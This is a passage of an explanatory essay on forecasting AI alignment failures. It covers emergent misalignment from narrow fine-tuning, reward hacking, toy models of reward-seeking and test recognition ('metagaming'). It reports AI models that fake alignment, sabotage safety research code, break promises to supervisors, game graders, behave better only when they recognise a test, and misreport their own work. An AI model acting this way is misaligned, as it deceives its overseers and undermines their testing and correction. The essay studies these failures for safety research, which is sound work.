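Rao and colleagues then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the apparently rapid recovery disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the recovered model again. They saw similar trends with medical advice. One possible explanation is that each good example influenced training more than each bad one because it contained more tokens.

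The internal signals didn't match the behaviour either. To look for sudden turns, Rao and colleagues compared the adapter's movement over the five steps before each point with its movement over the next five. Their measure is −1 if the weights keep moving in a straight line and +1 if they turn back completely. It spiked around step 200 of the first phase, without a corresponding change in misalignment. In later phases, the measure rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was getting better or worse. Gradient norms, which measure how strongly the training examples push on the weights, also gave no clear sign of a transition.

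This is good evidence against relying on those signals, and it shows that the speed of recovery can depend on something as superficial as length. It doesn't show that misalignment develops gradually. The scoring also has a threshold, so an answer whose alignment score falls from 90 to 31 doesn't count as misaligned, but one whose score falls from 31 to 29 does. Rao and colleagues point out that nobody has a smooth and reliable measure to use instead.

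Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, used graded scores and tested a smaller Qwen model every two training steps. When they trained it on bad medical advice, it began to make up facts almost at once. They put the start of malicious answers later, at steps 14 to 16, only 3 to 4 per cent of the way through training. By step 20, the average score for malice had reached 31 out of 100 with mildly bad data and 47 with strongly bad data.

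*Emergent Misalignment* concludes in its abstract that misalignment "evolves gradually with detectable precursor signals". That is fair in that there were intermediate scores, but the whole rise took only a few steps, so a developer who tested every 50 steps would have seen a jump.

It is also unclear how much warning the made-up facts gave of malicious answers. Park and colleagues report a lead of 18 to 22 checkpoints, which would be 36 to 44 steps. But they also report that made-up facts spiked from step 2 and malicious answers began by step 16, which leaves at most 14 steps. When they trained the model on bad mathematics, it made up more facts but hardly ever became malicious, so treating the increase as a warning would have caused a false alarm.

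### Why narrow training spreads

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that a model becomes bad in general more easily than it learns to give bad advice on only one subject. To teach a model only the narrow behaviour, they had to add a penalty for departing from the original model's answers. General misalignment achieved a lower loss and was more stable when they disturbed the model. Experts surveyed in advance failed to predict that narrow training would spread in this way.

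In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this. They tried different learning schedules but found no strong case in which a model learned its narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argued that the spread of misalignment is ordinary generalization. They recorded the original model's internal activity on the harmful training examples and on 822 test prompts. The closer a prompt's activity was to the average for the training examples, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average correlation between distance and malice was −0.73. There was almost no relation between distance and malice in the models' answers before fine-tuning.

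The predictive power is probably lower than this suggests, because Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer of each model where the correlation was strongest. But Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning helps predict how aligned its answers will be afterwards. Both results are about which questions will get bad answers, not when in training the change will come.

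The format of the training data mattered too. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, the code versions produced about half as much misalignment as the advice versions. This may help explain why bad medical or financial advice affects models more than insecure code does.

Li and colleagues also disagree with Soligo and colleagues about whether different kinds of harmful data produce the same internal change. Soligo and colleagues found a common direction in the models' internal activity that they could use to control misalignment. Li and colleagues found that the directions for medical and financial advice were similar to each other, but not to the one for insecure code. In a model trained on bad medical advice, 4.5 per cent of answers were misaligned. Removing that model's own direction reduced this to 1.3 per cent, but removing the direction from a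 model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3 per cent. A developer who assumed that the same direction controls misalignment in every model could therefore make a model worse.

Fine-tuned models can also be very sensitive to small changes in a question. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of the eight standard questions, which left the meaning largely unchanged. The malice score for the same question varied by an average of 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. So a model may answer a question harmlessly in a test but maliciously when a user types almost the same thing.

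Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) offer a more detailed mechanism in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*. Networks represent different concepts with overlapping patterns of activity, so training that strengthens one concept also strengthens those with similar patterns, including harmful ones. When the researchers removed the training examples closest to toxic concepts, misalignment fell by 34.5 per cent.

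Developers who need to keep all their training data can add other examples to it. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared four defences that a company could apply while customers fine-tune its models. The most effective was mixing in ordinary examples, chosen by how differently an aligned and a misaligned model predict them.

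### When learning to cheat changes other behaviour

Emergent misalignment can also follow reward hacking, without anyone choosing harmful training examples. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a model that learned about ways to cheat from documents or prompts and was then trained on programming tasks from the company's production systems. When it learned to cheat on these tasks, its scores on unrelated misalignment tests rose sharply.

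The model had never been trained on the behaviour in those tests. When researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about pretending to be aligned. When they asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

Beigi and colleagues saw similar timing in their programming model. Cheating became common at about step 164, and misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' questions began to rise about five steps later. The model's ability to explain the loopholes had passed the threshold Beigi and colleagues chose about 40 steps before either change. In both experiments, watching for misaligned answers would have revealed the problem no earlier than watching for cheating.

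The timing doesn't prove that cheating always has this effect. Anthropic's researchers had taught the model about cheating beforehand, which may have made both changes faster. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, reproduced some of the effect outside Anthropic and released their code.

Ordinary safety training on chat-style requests only partly solved the problem. Anthropic's model then behaved well in conversations but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. Three measures worked better: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The last, which Anthropic calls inoculation prompting, reduced misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, even though the model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time.

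Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, suggests that inoculation works because a model can learn how to do something without learning to be the kind of system that does it, as long as training keeps the two distinct. This fits the control experiment with the security class, in which training on the same insecure code did no wider harm when the user had asked for it. Mowshowitz doubts that inoculation would fully work on a sufficiently advanced AI. Inoculation also doesn't stop the cheating, so developers still have to find and close the loopholes.

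## Forecasting alignment failures

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model will be honest or accept shutdown, so developers rely on tests. How much they can infer from a test depends partly on how many cases it includes.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose a model fails on none of 10,000 requests drawn at random from those it will meet in use. If its true failure rate is q, the chance of getting n clean results in a row is

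(1 − q)ⁿ

If a developer tests a model on 10,000 requests and sees no failures, it can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.03 per cent. At that rate, the chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 requests is 5 per cent. In general, n tests without a failure put an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate at the same confidence level.

A model that fails 0.03 per cent of the time and handles a million requests a day fails 300 times a day. To be 95 per cent confident that it averages no more than one failure a day, the developer would need three million tests without a failure.

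This limit holds however sharply the network's output changes with its input, because the calculation concerns only how often a random request leads to a failure. For the same reason, the limit doesn't apply to an attacker who searches for requests that cause failures.

The limit no longer holds if people start using the model differently. Suppose only 100 of the 10,000 test requests asked the model to work alone for several hours. If the model failed on none of those 100, its failure rate on long tasks could still be as high as about 3 per cent. If long tasks later make up half of all use, the limit on the overall failure rate rises from 0.03 per cent to about 1.5 per cent.

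Finding no failures in one version of a model is evidence about the next version only if something connects the two, such as an assumption that failure rates change slowly.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A test that records only passes and failures discards useful information. A model that fails on a request once in 1,000 attempts will probably pass a single trial, just as a model that never fails on it would. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predicted failures in deployments much larger than their tests by measuring each request's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's response will show the unwanted behaviour.

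Much of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment is likely to include more dangerous ones. Jones and colleagues therefore studied how the highest probability rises with the number of requests, n. They converted each probability p into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate the size of rare floods, suggests that for many distributions the highest of n scores rises in a nearly straight line with log n. Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a test and extended it to larger n.

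For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the tenth most dangerous has an elicitation probability of one in a million and the most dangerous has a probability of one in 1,000. A line through these two points predicts a probability of about 3 per cent for the most dangerous of 10,000 requests, and 18 per cent for the most dangerous of 100,000. A tester who tried each of the 1,000 requests once would almost certainly see no failures.

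Jones and colleagues tried this kind of forecasting on Anthropic's Claude models, using requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. When the researchers went from 900 requests to 90,000, that share rose to 86 per cent. The method underestimated the probability in 34 per cent of cases. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did so in 72 per cent, which shows that typical requests poorly predict the most dangerous ones.

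Although 72 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts probably missed by factors of thousands.

The researchers also tested forecasts of misaligned actions. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave the model multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The error was 14 points on questions where no instructions in the test had made the model prefer the misaligned choice, which are the cases where developers most need a forecast. A model's answer to a multiple-choice question also may not match what it does as an agent.

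The method depends most on the assumption that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution. Developers can check whether the scores follow a straight line by collecting more data, but they can't learn from testing before release what people will ask afterwards. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to a model and that users may find new uses for it. Their forecasts also apply only to one fixed model, not to its next checkpoint.

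### A toy model of reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* (2026) proposes a simple mathematical model of how reward-seeking, one kind of misalignment, might develop during training. A reward-seeking AI model reasons about what the grader, meaning whatever scores its work, will reward, and acts on that reasoning. It may behave perfectly as long as the grader rewards what its developers want.

In the toy model, an AI trains in many environments, each with its own task and grader. On each attempt it either reasons about the grader or relies on a local habit, such as a standard fix for one kind of software bug. Its average reward in an environment is

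p · s₁ + (1 − p) · s₂

where p is the share of attempts that involve reward-seeking, s₁ is the average reward on those attempts and s₂ is the average reward on the rest.

When the skill gap, s₁ − s₂, is positive, training makes reward-seeking more common. Learnability is how quickly the AI improves at each approach with practice. The AI improves at an approach only by using it, so it improves slowly at one it rarely uses. Even if reward-seeking starts with no advantage, it can become the dominant approach if the AI improves at it quickly enough.

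Transfer is how much the AI's learning in one environment carries over to others. Thinking about what a grader checks might be useful in almost every environment, while a trick for one kind of bug is useful only for that bug. If so, each added environment strengthens reward-seeking in all the others, but strengthens a local habit like that trick only in its own. Above some number of environments, which the post calls the critical diversity, reward-seeking becomes stronger than the local habits.

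A simplified version of the model shows how the outcome can be abrupt but the boundary predictable. Suppose reward-seeking begins in 0.1 per cent of attempts and earns 0.5 more reward than local habits. This advantage shrinks at a rate of 1 per cent per training step as the habits improve. Reward-seeking transfers fully between environments and the habits don't transfer at all. With N environments, the log-odds of reward-seeking rise at a rate of

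N · p(1 − p) · skill gap

The factor p(1 − p) is small at first because the AI gets little feedback on an approach it hardly ever tries. After a long training run, the results are roughly as follows:

| Environments | Attempts that involve reward-seeking |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% |
| 15 | 0.4% |
| 19 | 2% |
| 20 | 10% |
| 21 | 97% |

A developer who tried 10 environments, then 15, would see p rise by only 0.2 percentage points and might expect little change at 21. But 1/p falls almost in a straight line, from 1,000 before training to about 500 with 10 environments and 250 with 15, so a developer who plotted it could predict that the change would come at around 20.

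The boundary is approximately the rate at which the advantage shrinks divided by the product of the initial skill gap and the initial share of reward-seeking, or 0.01/(0.5 × 0.001) = 20. If reward-seeking started ten times rarer, the boundary would be about 200. On a graph with logarithmic scales, these points form a straight line. *Physics of RL* reports a nearly straight boundary in more complicated simulations, including some where the environments differed.

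The developer would need the equations to know to plot 1/p, and thousands of attempts to measure a share as small as 0.2 per cent. The post also warns that its assumptions are unrealistic. For instance, it assumes that getting better at a task through local habits doesn't make the AI better at the same task when it thinks about the grader. One commenter thought that motives suited to a particular situation might help an AI find good strategies faster than general reasoning about reward, which would weaken the case that diversity favours reward-seeking.

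According to the post, testing the model on existing large training runs would be hopeless because nobody can isolate one assumption at a time in them. The post instead proposes creating known skill gaps in small language models, training those models, and checking whether reward-seeking spreads as the equations predict.

### When chance decides which motive wins

A boundary is harder to predict if the result also depends on luck. Researchers at Geodesic, an AI safety group, explored this in July 2026 with another toy model, in which the push that training gives an action is

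probability of the action × (its reward − the average reward)

If two actions earn the same reward, the one that starts out more common is reinforced more and eventually dominates. If they start out equally common, the one the AI happens to try more often in the first few steps tends to dominate. Two runs with the same settings can therefore end up favoring different actions.

Suppose an AI's honest attempts at a task earn 0.8 on average, because it can't solve every problem, while cheating always earns 1. At first the AI tries honestly 30 per cent of the time, cheats 1 per cent of the time and otherwise earns nothing, so its average reward is 0.25. Training reinforces each behaviour by its frequency times the amount its reward exceeds the average, which is 0.165 for honest work and 0.0075 for cheating. Honest work therefore takes over first. But once the AI is honest 98 per cent of the time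 and cheats 2 per cent of the time, the average reward is 0.804. Honest work now earns slightly less than average, so training starts to favour cheating. A developer who saw honest work take over might conclude that training had made the AI safe, even though further training would lead it to cheat.

Geodesic's researchers also modelled an AI with two possible motives that lead to the same actions in training but different actions afterwards. Runs with different initial mixes of the motives looked identical throughout training, but only the run that began with more of the good motive behaved well in new situations. The researchers stress that these examples don't prove that language models behave this way.

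Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tries to replace such arguments with measurements. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that separates the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several ways of training language models.

The framework predicts that more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking, even when total compute stays the same. This goes further than the toy model's prediction, because adding environments to the toy model also adds training, and either could be responsible for the effect.

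### Reward-seeking in a real training run

Reward-seeking is hard to detect by watching a model, because a model that seeks its grader's approval usually behaves like one that tries to help its users. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned one copy on invented articles and textbooks in which graders reward one style of code and users prefer another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy then writes code in the style its graders supposedly reward, the model puts the grader's preferences above the user's.

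The researchers applied this method to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints tended to side more with the grader. When the invented documents described a conflict between users and the company's leadership instead of one involving a grader, the model's preference changed comparatively little. Training therefore seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in particular, though the strength of the trend varied between tests.

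In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it couldn't finish its task without the tool. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

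When the model believes the grader values honesty, broken promises fall from 24 per cent at the early checkpoint to 9 per cent at the late one. A developer who tested the model only under that condition might think that training had improved it.

Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models whose motives they already knew. Redwood Research had trained a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat, and this version followed the grader much more than the original did. The difference between copies was 33 points for the original and 86 for the version trained to cheat. However, the invented documents may have had side effects. On the early o3 checkpoint, both sets reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, possibly because they made honesty more prominent.

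Two checkpoints are also too few to show whether the change in honesty was gradual. The coding tests covered more checkpoints, and their average score rose over the run, but a jump on a single test may not show up in an average.

Not every model follows this pattern. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This is consistent with the toy model, in which reward-seeking shouldn't win below the critical diversity. But nobody has measured the critical diversity for Olmo or o3, so for now the toy model can explain either result after the fact.

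### Tests that the model recognises

A model that reasons about graders may also detect safety tests. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examined the same kind of o3 checkpoints. On alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although this part of its training included no alignment tasks. The share stayed at zero on tests of engineering ability.

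The researchers use "metagaming" for any reasoning about grading or oversight that goes beyond what the scenario describes. Metagaming became more common on both kinds of test, and longer reasoning didn't explain the increase. But in many of the alignment tests, the rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed about the same. Recognising a test therefore doesn't always make a model behave better, partly because the model can guess wrongly about what the test rewards.

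If recognition does improve behaviour, it can reverse the trend that developers see. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and otherwise misbehaves as often as it would in real use:

| Version | Misbehaviour in real use | Tests recognised | Misbehaviour in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 20% | 0.8% |
| Second | 2% | 70% | 0.6% |
| Third | 4% | 95% | 0.2% |

Misbehaviour in real use has doubled with each version, but someone extrapolating the last column would expect the fourth version to be safer still. A smoother score wouldn't correct this forecast, because the test results already change smoothly.

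The 3/n limit on the failure rate is also unreliable if the model can recognise tests. If it recognises 99 per cent of 10,000 tests, only 100 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Finding no failures then limits the failure rate to about 3 per cent, rather than the 0.03 per cent that 10,000 tests would suggest. Jones and colleagues' forecasts have the same weakness, since they depend on the model treating test requests like real ones.

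Training a model to behave well may not remove metagaming, or reasoning about oversight. On a coding task that was impossible to complete, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent between the end of capability training and the released o3. On a test of whether the model would falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. OpenAI's researchers couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest for good reasons or had learned not to write down its thoughts about oversight.

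Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs through training partly because a model that reads about a grader's preference in a prompt may realise that it is being tested. In one test of reward-seeking, a model chose the user's preference over the grader's because it reasoned that graders would reward it for doing so.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had expected to launch GPT-6.1 Astra, a model better at doing complex work without human help, in October 2026, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that the company cancelled the release in late September because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

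Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within what users had authorised and whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). The second result is especially troublesome for a model that works alone, because people may rely on its reports to discover other failures.

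Researchers had foreseen the general danger. Two months earlier, Højmark and colleagues had written that they expected reward-seeking to grow as companies scaled up reinforcement learning, and Pachocki had warned that large training runs often surprise the people who run them. Neither mentioned this model or these two evaluations. OpenAI had a launch planned, so it presumably didn't expect the model to fail the evaluations.

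The case counts against the assumption that each new version will be at least as well aligned as the last. It is weaker evidence that failure is abrupt, because "didn't quite" suggests a narrow miss, and even a small decline can take a model below a fixed standard. The case also shows that testing can catch a problem nobody predicted, provided the model doesn't hide it and the company is willing to cancel a launch.

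### What developers can do

People who expect gradual failure favour staged release, in which a company offers a model to a few users before everyone else. If a service handles a million requests a day, releasing the model to 1 per cent of traffic covers 10,000 requests a day. A failure rate of 0.03 per cent would produce about three failures on the first day. But if the model fails once in a million requests, the company would have to wait 300 days for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

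Real requests reflect what people actually ask, and they are harder for a model to mistake for tests. Jones and colleagues suggest measuring elicitation probabilities on live traffic to forecast how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk. They have shown that their forecasts work on simulated deployments, but not yet on live ones. Staged release can't prevent harm that occurs before release, as in the Hugging Face break-in, or undo an irreversible first failure.

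Frequent tests of checkpoints make sense on any of the three views, since they can reveal a slow trend or narrow down when a sudden change occurred. In their article *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues urge developers to look for reward-seeking during training and not only after release. Apollo Research has gone further, shifting its priorities from testing finished models to studying how training shapes them. Tests of today's models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do", according to its *Apollo Update May 2026*. It also wants outside organisations to assess training runs as standard practice.

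The o3 results are good evidence that such checks can find something ordinary tests would miss. But they have to include situations where good and bad motives lead to different actions, because Geodesic's example shows that training runs can otherwise look identical. The checks also have to be frequent, because malicious answers appeared and became common within about 20 training steps in Park and colleagues' experiment with bad medical advice.

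Those who think many jumps come from measurement would add that developers should record probabilities as well as failures, and publish forecasts before they see the results. Howe correctly predicted when small transformers would learn to copy, which shows that such forecasts are possible for a well-understood skill. A published forecast of GPT-6.1 Astra's alignment scores would have shown how surprising their decline was.

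If failure may be abrupt, a safety margin is more useful than a trend. In the simplified model of reward-seeking, a developer could test the model before training to decide how many environments it can train in while staying below the boundary. If 3,000 attempts include no reward-seeking, its initial share is probably below 0.1 per cent, so the boundary should be at 20 environments or more. To train safely in 200 environments, the developer would need about 30,000 attempts without reward-seeking, and more to leave room for error.

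That calculation works only if the equations are right, and no one has yet confirmed them for a large language model. Safety margins in real networks can also depend on the kind of change. Chen and colleagues' model tolerated a great deal of random noise in its weights, but harmful training destroyed its refusals after moving the weights a much shorter distance.

The most demanding measure is proof before deployment. Certificates already provide such proof for small changes to an image or a few edits to a prompt, but a proof of honesty would need a mathematical definition of honesty. The safety cases that OpenAI has called for are structured arguments, which may have to rely on test results where no proof exists. A clean test result in a safety case is weak evidence unless the developer also states how many tests it ran, how it chose them, which checkpoint it tested, and why it believes the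 model didn't recognise that it was being tested.
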